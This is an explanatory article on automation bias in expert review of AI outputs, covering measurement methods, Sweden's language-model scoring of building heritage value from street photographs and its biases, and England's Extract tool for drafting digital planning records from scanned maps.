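# Automation bias in expert review of heritage and building records

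## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated prediction over other evidence, so that the person checking the prediction repeats its errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, and much of the later controlled evidence comes from medicine. It now also concerns heritage agencies, planning departments and building inspectors, because they increasingly receive an automated prediction before they judge a case. The prediction may be a label, score, outline, draft or recommendation about a building or record.

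A conservation officer, who advises a planning department on historic buildings, might open a record that shows a photograph of a street facade and a model's estimate of the building's heritage value, 60 out of 100. Heritage value is the historic, aesthetic and social worth that people assign to a building. A language model gave Swedish buildings a similar score, from 1 to 100, for visible signs of heritage value. The officer notices that the sash windows are plastic copies and that the cornice looks new, and she enters 45. She is the reviewer, the professional who checks the prediction and is responsible for the final judgement. A planner who opens the record the next year would read her 45 as an expert's opinion.

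If the screen had shown no number, she might have entered 30, or she might still have entered 45. Nobody can tell from the record, because it contains only the photograph, the 60 she was shown and the 45 she entered. Most of the measures below are designed to address this problem.

### Errors, and the terms next to them

A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting a wrong prediction, and an omission error by missing something because the software did not flag it. Suppose the officer's software also marks buildings that deserve a site visit, but does not mark a plain rendered house with a medieval timber frame behind the render. If she passes over the house because it has no mark, she makes an omission error. A colleague will find the error hard to spot afterwards, because the file looks the same as one for a house with nothing behind the render. A commission error is easier to spot because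 it leaves a record of both the prediction and the matching judgement.

Complacency is a drop in attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An officer with sixty records to clear and a public inquiry to prepare may stop looking closely at the photographs. Researchers disagree on whether complacency differs from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes the literature as divided and uses the two terms interchangeably. It is still useful in practice to separate complacency, which concerns how someone monitors, from automation bias, which concerns what they decide, because an officer can study a photograph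 with full attention and still adopt the software's answer.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, traces the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number has this effect. The size of the shift can vary, and it occurs whether or not the number is right. The officer who enters 45 has not accepted the 60, so she has made no commission error in the plain sense, but seeing the 60 may have shifted her estimate by fifteen points.

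Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right. Romeo and Conti treat it as the counterpart of automation bias and attribute both to trust that does not match what the system can do. The same reviewer may show both, rejecting good predictions about churches, which she knows well, and accepting bad ones about warehouses.

### From cockpits to language models

The term comes from cockpit research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials, in flight scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. They attributed the errors to a mental shortcut in which pilots relied on the automated cue instead of "vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the error begins before the decision, when the pilot should be gathering information.

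People miss things even without automation, so a test of automation bias needs an unaided group for comparison. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, made this comparison with 80 undergraduates. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and reported their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid was right on 88, gave no alert on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert, while the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

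Skitka had told the students that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so they had no good reason to side with the aid when it contradicted a gauge. They also didn't think the aid was infallible, and on average estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%. Because they were students doing a computer task, their error rates are not a guide to those of conservation officers, but the same design can be used with officers by having people judge the same cases with and without the automation.

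Researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single attention-based model of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research for governments by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines automation bias as the tendency of users "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". By this definition, the user has the contradictory information but gives it too little weight, which places the error later than the cockpit researchers did.

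Skitka had already distinguished the two possibilities, and a heritage office would have to respond to them differently. An officer who never opens the archive file needs a reason to open it, but easier access to the archive would not help one who reads the file and still sides with the 60. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment relevant to the officer who never opens the file. Its 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion in an annotation task when the correction took extra effort.

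### Counting the errors

To count commission errors, a researcher must know which predictions were wrong. This requires a reference judgement, which is an answer from someone who had not seen the prediction. The researcher scores both the software and the reviewers against it. The most direct measure is then the wrong-advice follow rate, the share of wrong predictions that reviewers follow.

wrong-advice follow rate = wrong predictions that reviewers adopted / all wrong predictions

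*Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a study of how people use guidance in data analysis, includes this measure in its survey of ways to gauge reliance. Used alone, the measure overstates the software's influence, because some reviewers would have reached the same wrong answer without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the same objection to any study that records only whether people accepted or rejected the output.

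Reviewers can make the same error as the software by coincidence, so researchers have one group judge the cases with the prediction and another judge them without it. The difference in errors between the groups on the wrongly predicted cases is the part that the software caused. Alternatively, in an independent-first review, each reviewer records a judgement before seeing the prediction and answers again afterwards, so researchers can see any change in each case. The switch fraction is the share of answers that reviewers change to match the software.

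Published rates of automation bias can differ widely just because researchers use different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an AI estimate, giving 560 assisted judgements. In 38 of these, the expert moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI estimate also was. The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 judgements include those where the AI estimate was on the correct side, so this error could not happen. If the AI had been wrong in 140 cases (an invented number), the same 38 reversals would be 27% of those cases.

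This gap widens as the software gets more accurate. If a system errs on one record in a hundred, reviewers who follow every wrong prediction do so in only 1% of the cases they review.

The switch fraction has the same problem. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, defines it as a share of cases. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, defines it as a share of only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which gives a larger number for the same behaviour.

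### A thousand records

To see how these measures fit together, suppose a department has 1,000 records, and a reviewer must say whether each building dates from before 1900. The software is right on 900 of them. Assume that experts working alone are 80% accurate, both on the records the software gets right and on those it gets wrong. When they can see the software's prediction, their accuracy is 95% where it is right and 45% where it is wrong.

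| | Records | Correct, experts alone | Correct, experts with software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 900 | 720 | 855 | +135 |
| Prediction wrong | 100 | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| All records | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | +100 |

The department gains 100 correct records overall, but the bottom row does not show that accuracy fell from 80% to 45% on the 100 records where the software erred. The wrong-advice follow rate is 55%, because on a yes-or-no question any wrong answer on these records matches the software's. The experts would have made 20 of those 55 errors unaided, so the software caused the other 35, which is 3.5% of all records reviewed.

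The 45% figure is made up, but it is close to a published result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when a simulated AI suggestion was wrong. The pattern of an aid raising the total score but worsening results where it fails also appeared in an older experiment by Skitka. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, and unaided students to 83.68. The aided group gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it failed.

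This does not show that the experts in the example should have trusted the software less. Working alone, they would have disagreed with it on 260 records, and the software would have been right on 180 of them and the experts on the other 80. A reviewer who knows only those odds about a disputed record does best to accept the software's answer every time. She would be right on 900 records and wrong on the 100 that the software got wrong, so her wrong-advice follow rate would be 100% even though her reasoning was sound.

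A high follow rate does not prove automation bias. A reviewer shows bias when she has other evidence available that would settle the dispute, such as a dated drawing or an old map, and either doesn't consult it or reads it and sides with the software anyway. Skitka's students had such evidence in the gauges in front of them.

The experts in the example did use some evidence of this kind. Assuming they never changed an answer that matched the software's, they accepted its answer in 135 of the 180 disputes where it was right (75%) and in 35 of the 80 where it was wrong (44%), so they could tell good predictions from bad to some extent. But they overruled the software wrongly on 45 records and rightly on another 45, which left the department with the same number of correct records, 900, as the software alone would have produced. Algorithm aversion might account for the 45 good predictions they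 rejected, and automation bias for the 35 bad ones they accepted. If they had kept all 80 of their correct unaided answers where the software was wrong, and still had 855 correct records where it was right, the total would have been 935. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* divides appropriate reliance into using good advice and refusing bad advice, and notes that researchers often measure the two separately.

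The gain in the bottom row also depends on how often the software is right. The experts gain 15 percentage points where it is right and lose 35 where it is wrong, so if their habits don't change, they break even when it is right 70% of the time. A model that reaches 90% on city streets could easily fall below 70% on farm buildings, where the same reviewers would do worse with it than alone.

### Movement in a score

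The officer's 45 does not fit this scheme, because she neither adopted the prediction nor rejected it. For numerical judgements researchers use the weight on advice, which many papers call "weight of advice":

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If she had given a score of 30 before seeing the software's 60, and then changed hers to 45, the weight would be (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5, meaning that she moved halfway to the software's score. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own score, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the software's. A negative weight means that she moved away from the software's score, and a weight above 1 means that she moved past it.

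Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how good the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a person who combines her own estimate with advice, weighting each by how precise she believes it to be. An estimate is more precise when its errors scatter less. If she believes the advice is r times as precise as her own estimate, she gives it a weight of r / (1 + r). That weight is 0.5 if she thinks the two are equally precise, 0.75 if she thinks the advice is three times as precise, and 0.25 if she thinks it is a third as precise. The officer's half-way move therefore makes sense if the software really is about as good as she is on buildings of this type.

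The model's score also has to be independent of the officer's. Rosbach and colleagues give 50% as a generally rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice, and note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. The model and the officer have looked at the same photograph, so if the new cornice looks old in it, both can err in the same direction, and averaging their scores will not cancel the error.

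The ratio is unreliable when her first score is close to the software's. Suppose she begins at 58 and the software gives 60. A final score of 62 yields a weight of 2, and a final score of 55 yields −1.5, although in both cases she may only have been wavering by a few points. If she begins at 60, the ratio is undefined because the divisor is zero. Many researchers cut extreme values back to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the anchoring. They use a variant based on absolute distances, which always falls between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. An officer who went from 30 down to 15, away from the software's 60, would still get a weight of 0.25. As a check, they also fit the final estimates in all cases at once, as a weighted sum of the experts' own estimates and the software's predictions, so that no single near-tie can dominate the result.

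These measures all need an initial score, which the officer in the opening scene never gave. Her department could ask for one before showing her the automated score, as in an independent-first review, or it could show the same photographs to comparable colleagues without that score. If those colleagues average 30 and the officers who see the automated score of 60 average 45, the second group has moved halfway towards it, but the comparison doesn't show which officers moved.

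Measures of movement suit heritage work well because they need no correct answer. *Personalized to Persuade* points this out about switch-based measures, which compare a decision only with the AI's advice, and the same is true of the weight on advice. An old map can settle whether a house dates from before 1900, but no document settles whether its heritage value is 30 or 60. A department can still measure that its officers shifted by fifteen points, but it needs a reference judgement to call that shift an error. The natural source is a blind check, in which someone who cannot see the prediction reviews a sample of the cases. If the people who supply the reference have seen the prediction, their answers will lean towards it too, so fewer predictions will count as wrong and part of the bias will go unmeasured.

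## Sweden's prediction of heritage value from street photographs

The conservation officer's score was an invented example, but similar scores have been used in Sweden. In the winter of 2024/25, researchers there had a language model score street photographs of buildings across the country, and the Swedish National Heritage Board used the scores to decide which extra buildings to count as having heritage value. *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values* (Johansson, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scores were produced, what the experts checked and which way the results are biased.

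### A gap in the registers

Sweden needed the data because of an EU law, the Energy Performance of Buildings Directive. It requires every member state to write a national renovation plan that describes its whole building stock and sets out how to cut energy use up to 2050. Sweden's final plan is due on 31 December 2026, according to *Underlag till den nationella byggnadsrenoveringsplanen* (2025), a background report for the plan by Boverket, the national building agency. A state may adapt the energy requirements for heritage buildings that new windows or outside insulation would spoil. To plan for that, it needs to know roughly how many such buildings it has.

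Sweden has no complete record of which buildings have heritage value. National listing covers about 13,000 buildings, or 0.15% of the stock. The Planning and Building Act also forbids owners to distort any "particularly valuable" building, but nobody has to list such buildings in advance, and an official may first recognise a building's value while handling a permit for it. Only some municipalities keep lists. Energy certificates, which record a building's energy use, also include heritage information, but it is unreliable and often omits even listed buildings.

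### From photograph to score

The researchers started with 272,174 multi-family and non-residential buildings that had energy certificates, so the data excluded ordinary houses and farm cottages. For each wall, they drew a sightline from the nearest road. They discarded lines that were blocked by another building, were longer than 50 metres or met the wall at a slant, then downloaded a Google Street View image for each remaining line. This gave them 281,018 images of 186,038 buildings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assessed every image and rated how well it showed the building. After the researchers dropped the poor views, they had results for 154,710 energy certificates. Where a certificate covered several buildings, they kept the highest score.

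The researchers first asked the model directly for a rating or a category, but its answers were inconsistent. *Can AI be used to future-proof built cultural heritage?*, an account by RISE, the research institute that ran the project, quotes one of them as saying that the model was "taking shortcuts". So they wrote a longer prompt based on the authorities' own checklists, which surveyors use to record what they see as they walk along a street.

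In *Automated Building Heritage Assessment Using Street-Level Imagery*, Dabrock, Johansson and colleagues (2025) print the prompt they used for Stockholm. They instruct the model to act as a heritage expert and fill in about 35 fields. Some fields are facts, such as the roof shape or the number of balconies, and others are judgements on a scale from 1 to 100, such as rarity or how positively people are likely to react to the building. They tell the model not to default to middle values. They also supply the building's address and tell the model to give a minimal score where there is neither evidence nor outside knowledge about that address. A well-documented street could therefore score higher than an obscure one with the same facades.

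For the renovation plan, the Heritage Board used only the heritage indicator score from the model's output. It first counted the buildings that qualified regardless of score: nationally listed buildings, those in a register of local protection called Räkna Q, and everything built before 1920. Buildings with a registered year of 1929 also counted, because the register uses that year as a default for anything older. These buildings have 45.4 million square metres of heated floor area. The Board then added the remaining buildings that scored 50 or more, which have another 5.0 million, about a tenth of the combined total. Together, the two groups make up about 10% of the floor area in the data. *Sammanfattning av Spår 3* (Andersson, 2026), a summary of a Heritage Board seminar, gives this share as the project's result.

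The Board set the cut-off at 50 so that the score would add only 1–2% of the stock, in line with its experts' estimates. The size of the added group depends heavily on that choice, because the model used only fifteen different values, with none between 40 and 50. About 77% of the newly included floor area scored exactly 50. A cut-off of 60 would have reduced the group from 5.0 to 1.2 million square metres, and a cut-off of 40 would have increased it to about 14 million.

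A score of 50 is also high for this model. Only about 7% of the floor area it scored reached 50, and about 2% reached 60. An officer who did not know this would probably take a building with a score of 50 for an average one, and her own estimate could then be too low.

### The Stockholm validation

Dabrock and colleagues could test the method against a full inventory only in Stockholm. The city museum's experts had already sorted the city's buildings into classes of heritage value, based on each building's history and surroundings as well as its facade. The experts did this without seeing any predictions, so their classes can serve as a reference judgement. The researchers merged the classes into high, medium and low. They then trained a second, conventional model to predict the class from the language model's answers, and tested it on buildings they had held back.

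They report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of buildings a model labels "high" that belong in that class. Recall is the share of buildings in that class that the model labels "high".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the museum put 100 buildings in the high class, and the model labels 80 buildings "high", 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. A model that labelled every building "high" would have perfect recall but poor precision, and its F1 would be closer to the precision. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

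| Information given to the trained model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None (classes assigned in their known proportions) | 0.35 |
| Language model's answers only | 0.60 |
| Register data only (construction year and building type) | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.71 |

In a city with good registers, adding photographs to data on a building's age and type improves the prediction by 0.05. Photographs help much more where the age is unknown. But without the register data, the trained model found fewer of the buildings in the high and low classes and put too many in the medium class.

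The 0.71 applies to a trained model that combines dozens of answers with register data. The researchers could not train such a model for the whole country because no comparable inventory exists outside a few places. For the national data, the Heritage Board instead applied a cut-off to one raw score. Dabrock and colleagues had themselves called a cut-off set by hand "arbitrary" and unsuitable for large-scale analysis. Experts helped the Board choose its cut-off, but nobody has published an F1 score for the result.

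### Fifty buildings in five towns

The researchers built a web map where experts could review the predictions. It shows the buildings in 3D, coloured from yellow to blue by heritage indicator score. For each building, the reviewer sees the facade photograph, the features the model extracted, the score and the register data in one view.

This layout lets her compare the photograph with the model's answers, but two items on the screen can agree without independently confirming each other. In one of the Stockholm tests, the researchers gave the model each building's construction year and then asked it to estimate the year from the image alone. Its answer differed from the supplied year in only 1 of 1,388 cases. The estimates were much less accurate when the researchers withheld the year, so the model had almost certainly been copying the year it was given. A reviewer who saw the two years side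 by side might have concluded that the model could date buildings accurately from photographs.

In December 2024, experts from the Heritage Board and Uppsala University met for workshops on the island of Gotland. They checked ten buildings in each of Visby, Nässjö, Gothenburg, Uppsala and Stockholm. Most of the buildings had a score of 50. The experts confirmed that all of them had features that people now associate with heritage value, and thought that some might qualify for official protection. Johansson and colleagues report that this check, together with the small number of buildings added, convinced decision-makers at the Board to use the scores.

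The experts looked only at buildings that the model had picked out, so they could not have found any that it missed. In the terms of the Stockholm test, they checked precision but not recall. They would have confirmed the same fifty buildings whether the model had found nearly all the valuable buildings in those towns or one in ten. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that valuable features in lower-scoring buildings may have gone unnoticed.

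It is also unclear how much the fifty confirmations reflect the buildings themselves and how much they reflect the influence of the score. The tool showed the score next to the photograph, and the paper describes no round in which the experts judged a building before they knew the model's assessment. Hiding the score would not have been enough, because buildings were on the list only if they had scored high. An expert who is told that a facade was selected for its heritage features will look for them, and will find some on most facades.

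The experts were asked a question that was easy to say yes to. Dabrock and colleagues suspect that heritage experts are generally reluctant to place a building in the lowest class, since that would deny it any value. If the experts would also have confirmed 45 out of 50 buildings picked at random, the fact that they confirmed all 50 they reviewed would be weak support for the score. The model and its reviewers were also looking for much the same things, because the prompt drew on the Heritage Board's draft checklist and on what its experts had pointed out in facade photographs.

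Most of the fifty would probably have passed a blind check too, given how few buildings score 50. But the workshop can't establish that, because doing so would have required including some low-scoring buildings in the sample and hiding all the scores.

Johansson and colleagues name automation bias as a risk and cite an experiment on whether people should judge before or after seeing an AI's answer, but they did not measure the bias in their own experts.

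The Swedish study's main safeguard is to take numbers and categories from the model instead of prose, because fluent text easily impresses people. Dabrock and colleagues give the same advice for the energy experts who write energy certificates, who are usually laypeople in heritage matters. The advice makes sense for a field such as facade material, which anyone can compare with the photograph. It offers less protection for the heritage indicator score, because a number alone can anchor a reviewer's judgment.

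### Which buildings score low

The workshop left recall unmeasured, but the registers give some idea of it. If a building already has legal protection, somebody has judged it valuable without the model's help. Johansson and colleagues compare the scores with those earlier decisions, by share of heated floor area:

| Group | Scored below 50 | Scored 50 or more | No usable image |
|---|---|---|---|
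| Nationally listed | 20.7% | 57.7% | 21.6% |
| Locally protected (Räkna Q) | 55.4% | 31.3% | 13.3% |
| Qualified by age | 36.2% | 44.8% | 19.1% |
| All buildings | 65.6% | 5.0% | 29.4% |

The locally protected buildings are the best stand-in for the ones the project was meant to find, because the gap in the registers was in local protection. More than half of their floor area fell below the cut-off, or 64% if buildings without an image are excluded. The researchers think this is because municipalities often protect everyday surroundings, modest designs and modern buildings, while the model gives higher scores to ornament, classical facades and signs of great age. Nationally listed buildings date from 1841 on average, and locally protected ones from 1921.

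The model never assessed buildings without a usable image, yet in the final categories they look the same as buildings that it scored at 10. Among buildings that ended up with no heritage value, those without a usable image account for about 136 million square metres, 27 times the area that the score added.

The scores also differ by income and material. The next table gives the share of energy certificates with a score of 50 or more. Income is the average disposable income per person in the surrounding area, in thousands of kronor a year.

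| | Built before 1900 | Built 1920–1944, except 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under 300 | 34.6% | 4.3% |
| Income 300–400 | 43.3% | 5.0% |
| Income 400–500 | 65.7% | 8.0% |
| Income 500–600 | 74.6% | 22.8% |
| Income over 600 | 78.0% | 31.6% |
| Wood facade | 24.8% | 3.2% |
| Plaster facade | 53.3% | 5.6% |
| Brick facade | 68.7% | 8.1% |
| Stone facade | 79.7% | 48.4% |

The score affected the renovation plan only for later buildings, because every building from before 1900 had already qualified by age. The percentages in the left-hand column, though the most striking, therefore changed nothing in the plan. Of the 9,266 certificates that scored 50 or more, 7,510 belonged to buildings that qualified by age, so the score could have added at most 1,756. The right-hand column covers most of these. In that column, a building in the richest areas was about seven times as likely to reach 50 as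 one in the poorest, a wider relative gap than in the left-hand column.

Some of this gap may not be error. The researchers point out that richer people tend to live in buildings with high heritage value, and that new building styles often appeared first in Stockholm. There, 69% of the buildings from before 1900 scored 50 or more, compared with 42% elsewhere. Income, material and city surely overlap, and the published tables separate them only by construction period. Some groups are also small. Only 450 certificates in the whole data set have a stone facade, and the model itself identified the material.

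The evidence of a real bias is stronger for wood. Wooden buildings are more common among those that municipalities have chosen to protect, yet the model gives them low scores. The exceptions are two timber construction types that are well established in the literature and score high. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the model reproduces a conservative idea of heritage.

### What the misses cost

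Johansson and colleagues reply that the Heritage Board used the scores only at the level of the building stock, and considered a few missed buildings less of a problem for that purpose. They are right about the national total. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would have nearly tripled the group that the score added, but raised the share of floor area with heritage value only from about 10% to 12%. A wrong label also has limited legal effect for now. The directive lets states exempt heritage buildings from its minimum standards for non-residential buildings, but Boverket chose not to use that exemption. The heritage passage in the government's draft plan, Klimat- och näringslivsdepartementet's *Sveriges utkast till nationell byggnadsrenoveringsplan* (2026), is also general. It states that careful renovation can help to keep such buildings in use, and that some measures may harm them or cost more.

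The reply is weaker below the national level. The model misses wooden buildings more often, and probably buildings in poorer areas, so a timber-built mill town could appear to have less heritage than it does. Random misses would matter little in a comparison between two municipalities. The Board used the results as totals, but the model had scored individual buildings, and each of Sweden's 290 municipalities received data on its own building stock, including the groups of buildings with assigned heritage value.

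Such a list could help many municipalities, which since December 2025 have had to show their particularly valuable buildings in their comprehensive plans. Only 23% of municipalities do so, according to the property trade paper Fastighetstidningen. Andersson notes in the seminar summary that many have no heritage expert on staff. The summary describes the tool as a way for heritage officers to screen buildings quickly, with AI doing the rough work and experts making the selection and the judgements. It also calls for training to prevent misuse.

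When the scores are used for screening, misses that hardly affect a national total become omission errors. An officer with two weeks to review a thousand buildings will open the records of those coloured as high-scoring on the map. She may judge each one carefully and still never look at the wooden workers' housing that scored 20.

### Judging without a fixed right answer

Some of the model's mistakes are easy to catch. It predicted 54 floors for three buildings. One was Turning Torso, a tower in Malmö that does have 54. The other two had three and seven floors in the register, and the tower was visible in the background of their photographs. Anyone who checks the register, or even just the address, can see that those two predictions are wrong.

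Nothing comparable exists for a heritage indicator score of 60. Both research papers stress that heritage value changes with society and is not fixed in the building. Two competent officers can score the same facade 40 and 60 without either being wrong. So a reviewer who disagrees with the model's 60 can't tell whether the model is wrong or she gives less weight to ornament. If she is busy or new to the job, it is easiest to conclude that the difference is a matter of taste and let the score stand.

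The photograph won't necessarily help the reviewer check the predicted score, because most old facades support more than one score. If she sees a 60, she may notice the cornice and the window surrounds, but if she sees a 30, she may notice the plastic windows and the new door. Either way, she can give honest reasons based on real evidence, though she would have given different reasons if she had seen a different score.

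The biases in the tables are even harder to catch in single cases. A score of 30 for a plain wooden house from 1925 looks reasonable, and a reviewer can easily explain each such score by details like few decorations or an altered porch. The pattern appears only when someone sorts thousands of scores by material and income. A reviewer who handles one record at a time could approve every score in good faith and leave the bias in place.

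Some scores are still better than others. Swedish building regulations advise officials on what makes a building particularly valuable. It may be an example of a once common type that has become rare, show how people used to live and work, illustrate the planning ideals of its time, or have served an important function in the local community. Several of these depend on facts that a facade photograph rarely shows. If the plain house was the first meeting hall of a local trade union, a score of 20 leaves out something that counts under the regulations, and an officer can point this out without deciding what the right score would have been. But she has to know about the union, and she is most likely to learn of it from an archive or a neighbour, so she needs a reason to consult them.

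Reviewers are also hard to check because there is no fixed answer. The Stockholm F1 scores measure agreement with one museum's classes, and the inventories in Halland and Örebro use different classes. A municipality without an inventory might build its first from the model's high-scoring buildings, after an officer has approved each one. If researchers later tested the model against that inventory, they would find excellent agreement even though both had left out the wooden houses.

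## Planning and archive records drafted by AI and corrected by staff

Many planning records, unlike heritage scores, can be checked against an original. For example, a council once drew the boundary of each conservation area on a map, and anyone with the map can compare a digital copy with it. English councils now use software to draft these copies, and their staff correct the drafts. Errors should be easier to catch here than in the Swedish scores, as long as staff check the drafts against the map.

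### What Extract drafts

Extract is a tool that turns scanned planning documents into digital records. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built it with the housing ministry, and every council in England has had access since June 2026. It handles three kinds of document:

- A conservation area is a place of special architectural or historic interest, where the council must consider whether new work would preserve or enhance the area's character.
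- An Article 4 direction withdraws "permitted development rights", which let owners make certain changes without applying for permission. In a historic street, it might mean that an owner has to apply before replacing a front window.
- A tree preservation order forbids people to fell or prune particular trees without the council's consent. It can cover a single tree or several hundred.

The Incubator estimates in *Extract evaluation*, its report on the tool, that England has 190,000 to 240,000 of these documents and that councils have published only 20–25% of them on the national planning data platform. An officer takes between 15 minutes and two hours to create a digital record by hand, while Extract produces a draft in two minutes on average.

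The software works in four steps, much as a mapping officer would. It finds the map in the document, then places it on a modern digital map, using printed names to find the locality and the shapes of roads and buildings to line the two up. Next it traces the boundary, or marks the trees, on the scanned map. Finally, it converts the traced shapes into coordinates.

The first step almost always succeeds if the document contains a map. The second can fail if the map is faded, has no names on it or shows open country, or if the area has changed a lot since the map was drawn. The tracing step is less reliable with dotted lines, hatching and crowded maps. In testing, Extract could not trace the boundary of the Regent's Canal Conservation Area in Camden from a map that also showed a second conservation area and several colours of building.

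The user chooses the document type and uploads the scan, and the software produces a draft. It then shows each element of the draft in turn. The user can open the original in a pop-up window, correct any errors and mark the record as complete, then download it for the council's own systems or the national platform.

### Correcting a draft and judging afresh

An officer who makes a record by hand has to look at every stretch of the boundary to draw it. If she skips a date, the field stays blank, and the next person to open the record can see the gap and fill it in. When an officer corrects an AI draft, anything she skips keeps the software's answer, and a date she checked looks the same as one she never read.

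An officer checking an AI draft also has more trouble knowing when to stop. A handmade record is finished when nothing is missing, but the draft looks finished from the start, so she has to decide how much checking is enough. She can accept a boundary in a moment but has to redraw it if she disagrees, and the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that people correct less when correcting takes extra effort.

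A reviewer who compares each tree in the draft with the scan will find trees that are in the wrong place, but she will not find a tree that the draft leaves out, because it has no entry to check. To find it, she must start from the scan and look for each tree in the draft. In the evaluation, 90–97% of drafts of tree preservation orders are expected to include every tree and zone in the original record, so 3–10% would lack at least one. England has roughly 200,000 such orders. If Extract drafted them all, between 6,000 and 20,000 drafts would be missing a tree or zone, and any gap that reviewers failed to catch would be an omission error.

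The evaluators also found many errors in records made by hand. They checked the dates on which councils made and confirmed tree preservation orders. Existing manual records had the date the order was made right in 66% of cases, compared with 93% for Extract's unreviewed drafts. For the confirmation date, the figures were 59% and 74%, and in about a quarter of cases the document didn't give one.

The manual shortfall in the first date came mostly from officers leaving the field empty (27%), and only 1% of the manual dates were wrong. For the second date, 7% of the manual dates were wrong, while Extract made no errors where the document gave the date. Where the document gave no date, Extract usually left the field blank, but in 1–2% of cases it filled in a different date from the same document. A reviewer who checks only whether the date appears in the scan will miss this error.

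An officer who accepted every AI-drafted date without checking it would probably produce better date records than her predecessors did by hand. There is more reason to correct boundaries carefully, because the AI's drafts of those are worse.

### What the evaluation measured

The evaluators ran Extract on 413 documents for which councils already had digital records, and compared the drafts with those records. For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, they called a draft good if its outline overlapped the manual one by at least 80%, using this measure:

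overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

For tree preservation orders, a draft counted as good if at least 80% of the trees and zones were close to the right place. A tree had to be within 10 metres of its correct position, and a zone needed only a 30% overlap, since zones are usually small and easy to redraw. The evaluators ran the whole set three times because the same scan can produce a different draft each time.

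| | Conservation areas | Article 4 directions | Tree preservation orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents tested | 211 | 80 | 122 |
| Estimated share with good mapping | 81–89% | 40–58% | 58–72% |
| Good in all three runs | 79% | 39% | 56% |
| Good in some runs, poor in others | 10% | 19% | 18% |
| Poor in all three runs | 12% | 42% | 26% |

Conservation areas did best because most of their maps came from recent appraisals and were easy to match to a modern map. Article 4 directions are often older, and some cover land with few landmarks.

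The evaluators expect from these results that users will need to make only minor edits in 59–72% of cases. This national figure is close to the figure for tree preservation orders because they make up most of England's documents. A conservation officer working on Article 4 directions would probably have more to correct, with about half of the drafts needing substantial work.

The 59–72% figure is also a forecast. The evaluators inferred it from the overlap between outlines and did not count the edits that users made. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), the ministry's launch announcement, presents it as an observation that only minor edits "were needed" in around two-thirds of cases. An officer who reads this before her first review may expect most drafts to be nearly right, and that expectation could affect how closely she checks them.

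In repeated runs across the test set, the AI produced a good draft every time for 64% of documents and at least once for 78%. For the 14% in between, the quality of the draft depends on the run. The staff member correcting it sees only one draft and has no indication that another run might have put the boundary somewhere else.

When the draft was good, users reviewed and corrected it in 5 to 20 minutes. The evaluators have no timings for poor drafts, so they assumed that fixing one takes as long as starting again, which they think is too pessimistic. On that basis, they estimate that a council with about 600 documents would need around 260 hours instead of 515. They have low confidence in the estimate because it is based on user tests with a small number of people.

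None of these figures gives the accuracy of the finished records. The evaluators scored uncorrected drafts and timed people correcting drafts, but they did not report how many errors remained afterwards. The report describes human review as "essential to produce good quality records" but does not measure what the review achieves. A five-minute review might mean that the document was simple and the draft accurate, or that the officer only glanced at the outline.

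A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Leaving aside any new errors that reviewers introduce:

records with an error left = drafts with an error × share of those errors that reviewers miss

Suppose that half of the Article 4 drafts have a serious mapping error, and that officers working by hand would make one in 5% of records (an invented figure). Reviewers would then have to catch 90% of the errors to match the accuracy of the handmade records. They may well catch that many when the software has put the map in the wrong village, but they may miss more of the smaller displacements.

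The comparison has two other weak points. The evaluators treated the manual outlines as correct, though they describe the manual process as prone to error, so some of the disagreements may be the officer's mistakes. The test also used only documents that someone had already processed by hand. Those still in filing cabinets could be older or harder to read, although the evaluators assume they are similar.

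### The outline at Mains Farm

One of the drafts that counted as good concerns an Article 4 direction on land at Mains Farm in Upper Beeding, West Sussex. Extract got the shape right, but its outline is slightly squashed and a little out of place. The draft scored just above the threshold, so nearly a fifth of the total area covered by its outline and the one it was scored against lies inside only one of them.

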